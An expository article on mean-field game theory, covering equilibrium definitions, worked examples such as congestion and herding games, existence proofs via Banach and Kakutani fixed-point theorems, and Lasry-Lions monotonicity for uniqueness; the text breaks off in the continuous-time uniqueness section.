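# Mean-field game equilibria: existence, multiple solutions, stability under learning and proposed remedies

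## What is a mean-field game, and what counts as an equilibrium of one?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of strategic behaviour in a very large population. Each player is too small to affect the whole, and is affected by the others only through an aggregate of what they do, such as how full a road is, what share of a town has influenza, or the interest rate that results from a country's saving and borrowing. Economists, engineers and mathematicians apply such models to traffic, crowds, epidemics, finance and energy production. The central concept is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that the players collectively produce when each expects it and responds to it as well as possible.

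One of the earliest examples of a mean-field game, retold by Guo and Laurière (2026) in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, is about when a meeting starts. The organisers announce a time, but the meeting begins only when a certain proportion of the participants has arrived. Each person dislikes being late and dislikes sitting in a half-empty room, so each wants to know when the meeting will actually start. That depends on when everyone else arrives, and no single person can change it by coming five minutes earlier. An equilibrium is a starting time such that, if everyone predicts it, their arrivals cause the meeting to start at that time.

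### From N opponents to one distribution

Suppose first that a game has a finite number N of players. At each time step, a player occupies some state (a position, a level of wealth, healthy or ill), chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The reward depends on the player's own state and action and on the empirical distribution, which is the fraction of players in each state taking each action. Suppose also that all players have the same reward function and dynamics, and that their identities don't matter, so if two players swapped places, the others would face the same situation.

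The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Finding one is hard when N is large. A player's policy may depend on every other player's state, so with ten possible states and a hundred players it has to cover 10¹⁰⁰ configurations. Anonymity reduces this number, because only the head count in each state matters. But it doesn't remove the deeper difficulty that the head counts move randomly, in a way that depends on everyone's policy, while everyone's best policy depends on how the counts move.

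Letting the number of players, N, go to infinity removes much of this difficulty. If random shocks hit the players independently, they average out, as heads and tails do over many coin tosses, and the distribution of the population tends towards a deterministic path. Probabilists call results of this kind propagation of chaos. Each player's weight in the distribution, 1/N, shrinks to zero. Each player then faces an ordinary one-person decision problem against a predictable sequence of distributions, and can act optimally knowing only the time and their own state. If a shock hits all players at once, the averaging breaks down and the path of the population stays random.

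The limit is an idealisation, but it is useful in practice because, under suitable assumptions, its equilibria can be proved to be approximate equilibria of large finite games.

### The model in discrete time

Guo and Laurière set out the theory in its simplest form, with finitely many states, actions and dates. Such a game has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a last date T, an initial distribution μ₀ of the population over the states, and two functions. The transition function Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) gives the probability that a player who takes action a in state s at date t moves to state s′. The reward function rₜ(s, a, νₜ) gives the player's reward at that date. Both functions may depend on the mean-field term νₜ, which gives, for every pair (s, a), the fraction of the population that is in state s and takes action a. Often they depend only on the fraction in each state, written μₜ. The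 mean-field flow ν is the sequence of mean-field terms from date 0 to date T. A policy π specifies the probability of choosing each action at each date and in each state.

Now hold a flow ν fixed and pick out one player, the representative agent. Write J(π; ν) for the total reward this agent can expect from policy π. Finding the best π is a textbook problem, and the agent solves it backwards from the last date. Let Vₜ(s) be the most that an agent in state s at date t can expect to collect from then on. Then

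Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V is zero after date T. An action that attains the maximum is optimal at that date and state. The population, by contrast, evolves forwards. If everybody uses π, the shares follow

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ),

with the sum over all states s and actions a, and with νₜ(s, a) = μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s).

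An epidemic example from the same monograph makes the two passes concrete. Players are healthy or ill, and at each date they either socialise or keep their distance. A healthy player who socialises falls ill with probability w times the ill share of the population; one who keeps away cannot fall ill. Ill players recover with a fixed probability whatever they do. Illness costs 1 per period and distancing costs c. Say the agent expects a particular infection curve. Working backwards, a healthy agent should keep away at date t when

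w μₜ(ill) × [ Vₜ₊₁(healthy) − Vₜ₊₁(ill) ] > c,

that is, when the risk of infection times the loss it would bring from tomorrow onwards exceeds the price of staying at home. An ill agent should never bother, because distancing costs c and does nothing for recovery. So much for the backward pass. The forward pass starts from μ₀, lets the whole population follow this rule, and computes the infection curve that results. If the agent had expected a severe epidemic, everyone stays at home and the computed curve may be mild, so that the expectation was wrong. A curve that comes out of the round trip unchanged is an equilibrium curve.

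The general definition uses two maps. The best-response map BR sends a flow ν to the set of policies that maximise J(π; ν). The flow map, Flow, sends a policy to the flow that arises when everybody uses it. A pair (π, ν) is a mean-field equilibrium if it satisfies

- optimality: π belongs to BR(ν);
- consistency: ν = Flow(π).

Substituting the second condition into the first leaves the single requirement that π belong to BR(Flow(π)). An equilibrium policy is therefore a fixed point of the map that applies Flow and then BR, so proving that an equilibrium exists means proving that this map has a fixed point.

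Under optimality, each agent takes the flow as given, which is correct in an infinite population. Consistency requires the agents' forecast to be right, so in equilibrium all players foresee the same flow without error. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as assuming that all agents are "rational in the same way". This is a strong assumption, and the definition doesn't explain how players arrive at their shared forecast. One might argue that clever players could work it out if there were only one equilibrium, but when there are several, they can't determine which flow to expect by reasoning about the game.

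The best response is usually a set of policies, because an agent may be indifferent between actions and because a policy can prescribe anything in states that nobody reaches. Two equilibria can therefore have different policies but the same flow, and people usually compare the flows. Also, an equilibrium policy is a best response to only one flow. As Laurière and colleagues point out, if the population deviates from that flow, players who look only at the time and their own state cannot adjust.

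Some mean-field games are simpler than the model above. In a static game, players move once, there is no state, and an equilibrium is a distribution over actions that is a best response to itself. In a stationary game, the horizon is infinite, the agent discounts future rewards, and consistency requires the distribution to stay constant from one step to the next when everyone uses the equilibrium policy. Individuals still move between states. For example, households can gain and lose wealth while the overall distribution of wealth stays the same. The starting distribution is therefore part of the solution, whereas in the model above it is given in advance.

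How far is a given policy from equilibrium? The usual yardstick is exploitability,

Expl(π) = max over π′ of J(π′; Flow(π)) − J(π; Flow(π)).

The exploitability of a policy π is the most one player could gain by switching to another policy while everyone else keeps playing π and the population flow stays the same. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy, and a policy with exploitability at most ε is an ε-mean-field equilibrium. Exploitability is in units of reward, so it does not measure distance between behaviours, as the small game below illustrates.

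### The same idea in continuous time

Much of the theory lives in continuous time, where states are points on a line or in space and the two passes become two differential equations. A simple case is an agent who moves along a line. The agent chooses a velocity u, random jolts of size σ push the agent about, and the running cost is u²/2 for the effort plus F(x, mₜ) for being at x when the population has density mₜ. Costs replace rewards here, so the agent minimises. Let V(t, x) be the least expected cost from time t onwards for an agent at x. Over a short instant, velocity u costs u²/2 and changes V at the rate u ∂V/∂x. The sum of the two is smallest at u = −∂V/∂x, which means that the agent heads downhill on the graph of V, faster where it is steeper. With this choice inserted, the value obeys

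−∂V/∂t = (σ²/2) ∂²V/∂x² − ½ (∂V/∂x)² + F(x, mₜ),

and the value at the final time T equals whatever terminal cost the game imposes. This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous counterpart of the backward recursion for Vₜ(s). If everybody moves at the velocity −∂V/∂x, the density of the population obeys

∂m/∂t = (σ²/2) ∂²m/∂x² + ∂/∂x ( m ∂V/∂x ),

starting from a known density at time 0. Here the first term on the right spreads the crowd out through noise, and the second carries it along with the chosen velocities. This is a Fokker–Planck equation.

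The two equations together form the forward-backward system of a mean-field game. The crowd's density m enters the first equation through F, and the slope of V enters the second. Because V is known at time T and m at time 0, a numerical solver cannot simply march from one end to the other, and the usual guarantee that an initial condition determines a unique solution does not apply. With finitely many states, the system becomes a set of ordinary differential equations, one for the value and one for the population share of each state, with conditions again split between the two ends of the time interval.

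Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, derived a more general pair of equations, in which the population can also affect the agent's dynamics. The agent treats the flow of distributions as an "exogenous signal" and solves its control problem, and the resulting behaviour must reproduce that flow. The paper calls these two steps a best response map and a measure-flow inducing map, and looks for a fixed point of their composition. Its model also allows K classes of agents, each with its own dynamics and distribution. Every agent responds to the average of the K distributions, weighted by class size. The method requires many players in each class.

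### A game with two options

Most of the questions about mean-field equilibria already come up in a game that is small enough to solve by hand. Every player chooses once between option 1 and option 0. Let p be the share of the population that picks option 1, let a be a baseline advantage of that option, and let β > 0 be the strength of the interaction. In the congestion version,

option 1 pays a − βp, and option 0 pays −β(1 − p),

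so that each option gets worse as it fills up. This is the one-shot case of a congestion example in Guo and Laurière. In the herding version the signs flip, and

option 1 pays a + βp, and option 0 pays β(1 − p),

so each option gets better as it fills up. Congestion could describe two roads, herding two messaging apps. A policy is just a probability of choosing option 1, and consistency requires that probability to equal the share p.

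When a = 0, the congestion game has exactly one equilibrium, p = 1/2. Option 1 beats option 0 by β(1 − 2p), so if p is below 1/2, the only best response is to choose option 1 for certain. The share would then be 1, so no p below 1/2 is an equilibrium, and by symmetry no p above 1/2 is either. At p = 1/2 the two options are equally good, so every probability is a best response, including 1/2, which reproduces the share.

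Under herding the difference is β(2p − 1), and the game has three equilibria, p = 0, 1/2 and 1. At p = 0 option 0 is strictly better, so everyone picks it and the share is 0, as assumed. Likewise, everyone picks option 1 at p = 1. At p = 1/2 players are indifferent, so half of them choosing each option is consistent with their preferences. No other share is an equilibrium, because everyone would rather pick option 0 when p is strictly between 0 and 1/2, and option 1 when p is strictly between 1/2 and 1.

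The even split is an equilibrium of both the congestion game and the herding game, but the two games respond differently to a small imbalance. If a few too many people pick option 1, option 0 becomes the better choice under congestion. Under herding, option 1 becomes the better choice and the imbalance grows. The definition of equilibrium doesn't capture this difference because it is a condition on one flow and ignores nearby flows. The infinite population also removes an incentive to switch that exists in a finite herding game. If 100 players are evenly split, a player who switches turns a group of 50 into one of 51 and gains β/100. This gain goes to zero as the number of players grows, so the even split counts as an equilibrium in the limit.

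Exploitability is easy to compute here. It equals the payoff gap between the options times the share of the population on the worse one.

| With a = 0 | Congestion | Herding |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of option 1 at share p | β(1 − 2p) | β(2p − 1) |
| Equilibria | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| Exploitability for p ≤ 1/2 | β(1 − p)(1 − 2p) | βp(1 − 2p) |
| Average payoff | −β[p² + (1 − p)²] | β[p² + (1 − p)²] |

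In the herding game, p = 0.01 and p = 0.49 have the same exploitability, 0.0098β, although the first is near the equilibrium where nobody picks option 1 and the second is near the even split. Exploitability is at most only β/8, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. Low exploitability therefore means that nobody can gain much by deviating, but it isn't enough to determine which equilibrium is near.

### Neither a stand-in for society nor a planner

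The representative agent of a mean-field game is in effect a random member of the population, whose own choice has no effect on the aggregate. In macroeconomics, the term can instead mean a single fictitious household that stands in for the whole economy, so that its consumption, scaled up, is aggregate consumption. Members of a mean-field population use the same policy but can end up in different states because their luck and starting points differ, so the outcome can include inequality. In the Aiyagari model, a standard macroeconomic model that fits the mean-field framework, infinitely many households whose luck and wealth differ take the wage and interest rate as given, and their combined decisions determine both. A model with a single stand-in household would have no distribution of wealth.

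An equilibrium also generally differs from what a benevolent planner would choose. The planner picks one policy for everybody and maximises J(π; Flow(π)), knowing that a change of policy changes the flow. This problem is known as mean-field control. The agent instead maximises J(π; ν) with the flow ν held fixed, and consistency then requires that ν = Flow(π). In the epidemic example, a healthy person who stays at home also lowers everybody else's risk at later dates, which the planner takes into account but the agent has no reason to.

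In the two-option game under congestion, the equilibrium and the planner's choice coincide when a = 0, because the even split also maximises the average payoff. If option 1 has an advantage of a = β/2, players join it until both options have a payoff of −β/4, which happens at p = 3/4. The planner would stop at p = 5/8, where the average payoff is about −0.22β. In general, for advantages smaller than β, the equilibrium share is 1/2 + a/(2β) and the planner's is 1/2 + a/(4β). Self-interested players therefore move twice as far from the even split as the planner would, because a person who joins option 1 ignores the extra crowding this causes for those already there.

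Under herding with a = 0, a planner would want everybody on the same option, and either will do. Two of the three equilibria achieve this, and the third, an even split, gives half the average reward. Laurière and colleagues measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the best average reward a planner could achieve divided by the average reward in the worst equilibrium. For this game it is 2. The loss can be far worse, even when the equilibrium is unique. In a mean-field prisoner's dilemma that they describe, a cooperator receives 3 times the share of cooperators minus the share of defectors, and a defector receives 4 times the share of cooperators. Defecting always gives exactly 1 more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium is universal defection, where everyone gets 0. Universal cooperation would give everyone 3.

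### Where the theory came from

Games with a continuum of players are older than mean-field games. In *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, Schmeidler (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to static games in which no single player has any effect on the aggregate, using mathematics that economists had developed for markets with a continuum of traders. Schmeidler also showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which players need not randomise. Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1988) studied anonymous sequential games, in which a large population plays over time. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the aggregate distribution evolves without randomness, and Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the result to populations that face aggregate uncertainty.

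Two groups developed the differential equations for mean-field games at about the same time, in the mid-2000s. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, chose the name by analogy with statistical physics, where a particle responds to the average effect of all the others. Their players have limited information and choose a strategy based on the macroscopic state that everyone's actions produce. Huang and colleagues came from control engineering and were motivated by problems such as power control in wireless networks. They wanted strategies that an agent could follow with only local information, since exact Nash strategies would require each agent to know the state of all the others. They called their approach Nash certainty equivalence.

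The newer theory differs from Schmeidler's mainly in how it represents the players. A non-atomic game gives every player a label, say a number between 0 and 1. Once each labelled player is subject to independent chance, it is no longer obvious that "the fraction of players who are ill" makes sense, because a continuum of independent random outcomes is generally too irregular to average by ordinary integration. Mathematicians have solved this problem, but the methods are fairly technical. As Laurière and colleagues explain, a mean-field game avoids the problem by not labelling individual players. It models one agent and that agent's probability distribution, and the consistency condition requires the population to have the same distribution.

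Lasry and Lions described their mean-field game equations as "essentially well-posed", by which they meant that each has a single solution. In *Selected topics in mean field games*, a survey written about fifteen years into the subject, Cardaliaguet and Delarue instead describe a "typical lack of uniqueness" and say that how to select an equilibrium is still poorly understood.

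## When does an equilibrium exist?

Some maps have no fixed point (adding 1 to a number, for instance), so defining an equilibrium as a fixed point of Flow followed by BR doesn't guarantee that a game has one. Most existence proofs use one of two fixed-point theorems. Under strong assumptions, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one equilibrium and gives a way to compute it. Kakutani's theorem requires little more than continuity, but it doesn't show how many equilibria there are or how to find one.

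### Banach's theorem

A contraction is a map that brings any two points closer by a fixed factor. By Banach's theorem, applying a contraction repeatedly leads from any starting point to its only fixed point. Guo and Laurière use this for finite games, assuming that every flow has exactly one best response, that a change of size δ in the flow changes that response by at most L_BR δ, and that a change of size δ in the mean-field term changes the transition probabilities by at most L_P δ. The size of a change is the largest change in any single probability.

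They show that a change of size δ in the policy then changes the flow by at most L_Flow δ, where

L_Flow = Σ (L_P + |S||A|)ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T,

and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The sum comes from following the difference between two populations forwards in time. At each date, the difference carried over from the previous date can grow by a factor of L_P + |S||A|, and the difference between the two policies adds to it. If L_Flow × L_BR < 1, the round trip from flow to policy and back is a contraction, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

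This bound grows quickly. With two states, two actions, T = 10 and transitions that don't depend on the population, L_Flow is 1,398,101, so the condition holds only if the best response hardly changes. Much of the bound's size is due to how differences are measured. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) makes the same argument with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In that measure, the factor for this example is at most 11.

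Requiring a unique best response is a more serious restriction. A finite game always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a unique best response must be deterministic. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a best response that varies continuously with the flow must be the same against every flow. The theorem therefore covers only finite games in which one policy is optimal whatever the other players do, such as Guo and Laurière's example, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0.

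The contraction argument is more useful when actions are continuous. Suppose each player chooses an effort x, which can be any real number, and receives the payoff x(cm + b) − x²/2. Here m is the average effort, b is positive, and c measures how much others' effort raises the return on one's own. The best response is x = cm + b. If c = 1/2, players who expect m = 0 choose b, players who expect m = b choose 1.5b, and further rounds approach 2b, the only equilibrium. The best-response map is a contraction whenever c lies strictly between −1 and 1. In continuous time, contraction proofs often need a short horizon or weak interaction, although Guo and Laurière point to models where extra structure makes them work for any horizon.

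### Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani's theorem applies to maps that send each point to a set of points, as the best-response map does. Let K be a non-empty subset of a Euclidean space that is both compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). Suppose the map sends every point of K to a non-empty convex subset of K and has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if xₙ → x and yₙ → y, and each yₙ belongs to the image of xₙ, then y belongs to the image of x. Then some point of K belongs to its own image.

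With this theorem, Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states, actions and dates has an equilibrium whenever its rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the mean-field term. Their K is the set of policies. A policy is a list of probability distributions over actions, one for every date and state, so K is compact and convex. The map sends a policy π to the set of policies that, at every date and in every state, use only actions that are optimal against Flow(π). This set is nonempty because the number of actions is finite. It is convex because a mixture of two of its policies uses only actions that one of them uses.

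The closed graph requires continuity. A small change in the policy changes the flow only slightly and therefore, by backward induction from the last date, changes the value of each action only slightly. Consider a convergent sequence of policies whose best responses also converge. The responses late in the sequence use every action that the limiting response uses. Each such action is therefore optimal against the flows of the corresponding policies and, because the values are continuous, also against the limiting flow.

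The proof fails without the requirement that a policy be optimal in every state, because the set of policies that maximise expected reward may not be convex. Suppose an agent can move to town A or town B, and each town offers a good job and a bad one. One policy is to go to A and take the good job there, but to take the bad job if in B. Another is to go to B and take the good job there, but to take the bad job if in A. Both policies earn the maximum, because the agent never reaches the town where it would take the bad job. A half-and-half mixture of the two in each state takes the bad job half the time, so it earns less than the maximum.

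Working with distributions over states and actions instead of policies also avoids the problem. Let dₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at date t. For a fixed flow, the expected reward is Σ dₜ(s, a) rₜ(s, a, νₜ), which is linear in d. The constraints on d are also linear. It must start from μ₀, and the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of having moved there. If two distributions are optimal, their average satisfies the constraints and gives the same expected reward, so the optimal distributions form a convex set. In the example of the two towns, averaging sends half the agents to each town, and all of them take good jobs. Dividing dₜ(s, a) by the total probability of state s turns the distribution back into a policy.

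*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2016) uses this approach to prove existence over an infinite horizon, with a technique that goes back to Jovanovic and Rosenthal. For finite-state games in continuous time, *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) likewise looks for the fixed point in the state of the population, because the standard argument with best responses fails when costs aren't strictly convex. It proves that an equilibrium exists, possibly only with randomised policies, if the costs are continuous and the transition rates are Lipschitz in the population's distribution (the change in the rates is at most proportional to the change in the distribution).

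### Why players may need to randomise

Cui and Koeppl describe a game in which everyone starts in the centre, moves left or right, and then pays a penalty equal to the share of the population on the same side. This is essentially the congestion version of the two-option game with a = 0, whose only equilibrium is an even split. A deterministic policy sends everyone to the same side, so it can't be an equilibrium.

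A graph shows how this fits Kakutani's theorem, with the share p of players going left on the horizontal axis and the best-response probability of going left on the vertical axis. The best response is 1 for p below 1/2, 0 for p above 1/2, and any probability at 1/2. The graph therefore has two horizontal pieces joined by a vertical segment, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2. If players can't randomise, only the two ends of the segment remain, so the set of best responses at 1/2 is no longer convex and the graph misses the diagonal.

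This equilibrium can occur without any player randomising. If half the players always go left and the other half always go right, the flow is the same and nobody gains by switching. Schmeidler's result on equilibria without randomisation concerns populations that can split in this way. In a mean-field game, everyone follows the same policy, so a split has to appear as randomisation within that policy.

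This kind of indifference is unavoidable in nontrivial finite games. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, proves this for players who face a constant population distribution. The distributions against which a given deterministic strategy is optimal form a closed set. Together these sets cover the connected space of all distributions, so if more than one strategy is ever optimal, at least two of the sets overlap. Neumann also shows that the optimal strategies against a distribution are exactly the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones. This reduces the search for equilibria to finitely many cases, one for each combination of optimal actions.

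### A game with no equilibrium

Even when players can randomise, an equilibrium may not exist if rewards jump as the population's choices change. Let p be the share of the population choosing option 1, and suppose that option 1's reward is 1 higher than option 0's when p is at most 1/2, and 1 lower otherwise. A subsidy that ends as soon as more than half the population claims it could work like this. If p is at most 1/2, everyone prefers option 1, so p would have to be 1. If p is above 1/2, everyone prefers option 0, so p would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no equilibrium.

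This game violates only one hypothesis, the continuity of rewards. The set of policies is the interval from 0 to 1, and each set of best responses is a single point, which is convex. But the graph of the best-response map isn't closed, because the best response is 0 for p just above 1/2 and 1 at p = 1/2. The vertical segment from the left/right game is missing because players are never indifferent. If the advantage fell continuously from 1 to −1, however steeply, the game would have an equilibrium where the advantage is zero.

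The game doesn't even have an approximate equilibrium, because exploitability is 1 − p when p is at most 1/2 and p when it is above, so it is never less than 1/2. But every version with finitely many players has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. If N players each choose option 1 with probability q, the realised share is random, and the expected advantage of option 1 falls continuously from 1 at q = 0 to −1 at q = 1. For large N it is zero at some q near 1/2. Random variation in the share smooths out the jump, but this variation vanishes as N goes to infinity. So a game with a sharp payoff threshold can have equilibria for every N that approach a policy which is not an equilibrium of the limiting game.

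### Relaxed controls in continuous time

In continuous time, the set of ordinary policies is no longer compact. Suppose an agent alternates between velocities −1 and 1, switching more and more often. The agent's path approaches standing still, but the cost of effort, u²/2 at velocity u, remains 1/2. The controls don't converge to any function of time, but they do converge to a relaxed control, which is a policy that may randomise over actions at each moment. Here the limit gives each velocity probability 1/2 at all times, so it has the right average velocity, 0, and the right cost, 1/2. Formally, a relaxed control is a measure q(dt, da) = qₜ(da) dt on pairs of times and actions, and an ordinary ("strict") control is the special case in which each qₜ puts all its weight on one action. If the set of actions is compact, so is the set of relaxed controls.

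Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*, builds a general existence proof on this idea. Instead of choosing a control and working out the resulting path, the agent directly chooses P, a joint probability distribution of controls and paths, subject to the condition that the paths obey the dynamics. For an agent on a line with drift b and noise σ, the condition is that, for every smooth test function φ,

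φ(Xₜ) − ∫₀ᵗ ∫ [ b(s, Xₛ, μₛ, a) φ′(Xₛ) + ½ σ²(s, Xₛ, μₛ, a) φ″(Xₛ) ] qₛ(da) ds

is a martingale, meaning that its expected future change is zero whatever has happened so far. The integral is the change in φ that the dynamics predict, so the actual change has to match the predicted one on average.

When the flow μ is held fixed, both this condition and the expected reward are linear in P. The agent's problem is then an infinite-dimensional linear programme, so the agent's best responses form a convex set, even if there are many. Lacker first assumes that the action set is compact and that b and σ are bounded. The feasible distributions then lie in a compact set and vary continuously with μ, so the best-response map has a closed graph. An equilibrium in relaxed controls then exists by Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces.

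An equilibrium in ordinary controls would be easier to interpret than one in relaxed controls, and Lacker obtains one in two steps that don't change the distribution of the population at any date. The first step replaces the relaxed control with its average given the current time and state. By a theorem of Brunick and Shreve, there is a process that follows this averaged control and has the same distribution as the original at every date, so the flow and the expected reward stay the same. The second step replaces the remaining randomisation with a single action. It needs a convexity condition, which typically holds if the action set is convex, the noise doesn't depend on the action, the drift is affine in the action and the reward is concave in it. For example, an agent who mixes velocities −1 and 1 equally can choose velocity 0 instead, which gives the same average drift without the effort.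 The left/right game has no middle action, so the randomisation stays.

Lacker acknowledges that theorems of this kind are of little use for computing an equilibrium. The same is true of most existence proofs based on Kakutani's theorem or related fixed-point theorems.

### Unbounded actions

In the effort game above, let c = 1. The best response to an average effort of m is m + b, which is always larger than m, so there is no equilibrium. The rewards are continuous and the best response is unique, but existence fails because the set of possible efforts is not compact. If effort had a ceiling, everybody working at the ceiling would be an equilibrium, and the effort in that equilibrium would grow without bound as the ceiling rose.

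Growth and coercivity conditions rule this out by heavily penalizing large actions. In Lacker's version, the benefits that depend on the state x and on the population grow no faster than the p-th powers of their sizes, while the cost of an action a grows at least like |a|^p′, with p′ > p. Campi, Di Persio and Zorzi (2026) use the same framework in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* and explain that the cost of large actions bounds the average of |a|^p′ under an optimal control. The strict inequality p′ > p then prevents a vanishing fraction of the population from going off to infinity while still contributing to the average of |x|^p, as compactness requires here. The proof first imposes a ceiling on the actions and coefficients, finds an equilibrium, and then raises the ceiling. Since the bounds don't depend on the ceiling, a subsequence of the equilibria converges.

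The effort game fits this framework if x is the distance that an agent moves in one unit of time. The cost is quadratic, so p′ = 2, but the benefit xm also grows quadratically when x and m grow together, so p′ > p fails. If the benefit is x(√|m| + b) instead, p = 3/2 is enough and the theorem applies. For b = 1 there is an equilibrium at m ≈ 2.62. The condition p′ > p isn't necessary for existence, since the original game with c = 1/2 violates it and still has an equilibrium. Lacker notes that the theorem excludes some games with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and finds this unsurprising because a counterexample exists.

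If the population's influence on costs is bounded, a simpler argument works. Cannarsa and Mendico (2019), in *Mild and Weak Solutions of Mean Field Games Problem*, study players without noise who may, for example, control their acceleration. The running cost of a control u lies between c₀|u|² − c₁ and c₁ + |u|²/c₀, and the terminal cost is never larger than G in absolute value. An optimal control u* can't cost more than doing nothing, so

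c₀ ∫|u*|² dt − c₁T − G ≤ c₁T + G,

and therefore ∫|u*|² dt ≤ 2(c₁T + G)/c₀, whatever the other players do. Together with a bound on how spread out the initial distribution is, this confines the search to a compact set of probability distributions over paths, where the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem applies.

Randomisation is unnecessary when the optimal action is unique. Dianetti, Nendel and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Pasting of Equilibria and Donsker-Type Results for Mean Field Games* for one-period games with unbounded actions, under growth and coercivity conditions. They note that the coercivity condition is not needed if the action set is compact.

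### Stationary equilibria

In a stationary equilibrium, the starting distribution m must be found along with the policy. Neumann proves that such an equilibrium exists in discounted continuous-time games with finitely many states and actions, under the same continuity assumptions as for time-varying equilibria. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the map that sends m to the set of distributions that some optimal strategy against m leaves unchanged. The fixed point lies in a finite-dimensional space, even though the horizon is infinite, because the unknown is a single distribution over finitely many states.

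However, a stationary policy doesn't determine the distribution. In the epidemic game, suppose that players dislike keeping away from others so much that nobody ever does it. Let w again be the infectiousness of the illness, i the ill share, and ρ the probability that an ill player recovers. New infections, w i (1 − i), balance recoveries, ρ i, at i = 0 and, if w > ρ, at i = 1 − ρ/w. With w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, there is one stationary equilibrium without illness and another in which half the population is ill, and both have the same policy. With a finite horizon and a given initial share of ill players, the game would have only one equilibrium flow.

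According to *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025), a stationary equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game that starts from its distribution m. Höfer (2026), in *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods*, partly answers whether a population that starts elsewhere converges to a stationary equilibrium. The result covers discounted potential games, in which the solutions of a certain planner's problem are equilibria. In these games, if an equilibrium flow keeps returning arbitrarily close to a distribution as time goes to infinity, that distribution is a stationary equilibrium. Every equilibrium flow therefore converges to the stationary equilibrium if there is only one. If there are several, the result doesn't rule out a flow that drifts among them forever.

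## What guarantees that the equilibrium is unique?

Banach's theorem gives uniqueness only if players respond weakly enough to the population. Lasry and Lions found a condition that restricts the direction of the interaction instead of its strength. It requires that, on average, an option become less attractive as more of the population uses it.

### Lasry–Lions monotonicity

For finite games in discrete time, Guo and Laurière state the condition in two parts. The transition probabilities must not depend on the mean-field term. And for any two different mean-field terms ν and ν′, at every date t,

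Σ [ rₜ(s, a, ν) − rₜ(s, a, ν′) ] [ ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a) ] < 0,

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The second bracket is positive for the pairs (s, a) that are more crowded under ν. A negative sum means that, on average, these pairs pay less under ν than under ν′. If the reward is a fixed amount minus λν(s, a), with λ > 0, the sum is −λ Σ (ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a))², so the condition holds.

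In the congestion version of the two-option game, moving from a share p′ to a share p changes the payoff of option 1 by −β(p − p′) and the payoff of option 0 by β(p − p′), since the baseline advantage a cancels. The shares of the two options change by p − p′ and −(p − p′). Multiplying each option's payoff change by its share change and adding the results gives −2β(p − p′)². Under herding the sum is +2β(p − p′)², which has the wrong sign for monotonicity whenever p and p′ differ.

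The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose that (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) are equilibria with different flows. Let R(ν′ | ν) be the sum of rₜ(s, a, νₜ) ν′ₜ(s, a) over all dates, states and actions. This is the expected total reward of an agent whose own states and actions have the distribution ν′ while the population follows ν. In the first equilibrium nobody gains by switching to π′, and in the second nobody gains by switching to π, so

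R(ν | ν) − R(ν′ | ν) ≥ 0 and R(ν′ | ν′) − R(ν | ν′) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

Σ [ rₜ(s, a, νₜ) − rₜ(s, a, ν′ₜ) ] [ νₜ(s, a) − ν′ₜ(s, a) ] ≥ 0,

now summed over dates as well. But monotonicity makes this sum negative at every date on which the flows differ, and it is zero on the others. The total is therefore negative, a contradiction.

The proof uses the requirement on transitions when it treats R(ν′ | ν) as the reward from switching to π′. An agent who switches to π′ has the distribution ν′ only if the agent moves between states in the same way in both populations. Otherwise the agent has some third distribution, and the terms in the proof no longer match.

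A small example shows that uniqueness can then fail. Players first choose between an old method, which succeeds with probability 1/2, and a new one, which succeeds with probability equal to the share of the population that tries it. At the next date, success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. At both dates, each player also loses 0.1 times the share of the population that is in the same state and takes the same action, so the rewards satisfy the inequality. The new method always works if everyone tries it and never works if nobody does. In both cases, copying the others raises a player's chance of success by 1/2, which outweighs the crowding penalties, so the game has at least two equilibria.

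The theorem guarantees a unique flow, but equilibrium policies can still differ in states that nobody reaches. Guo and Laurière therefore claim a unique policy only if the best response to the equilibrium flow is unique.

Rewards often depend only on the share of players in each state. The sum is then zero for two mean-field terms with the same state shares but different actions, so the strict inequality fails. If the sum is only assumed to be never positive, the proof still shows that both optimality inequalities are equalities, so each of the two equilibrium policies is a best response to both flows. If best responses are unique, the policies coincide and so do the flows. Otherwise there can be many equilibria. For example, if rewards don't depend on the population, the sum is always zero, and players who are indifferent between actions can produce many different flows.

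### The proof in continuous time

With costs instead of rewards, the inequality changes direction. The running cost F and the terminal cost G must both satisfy

∫ [ G(x, m₁) − G(x, m₂) ] d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≥ 0

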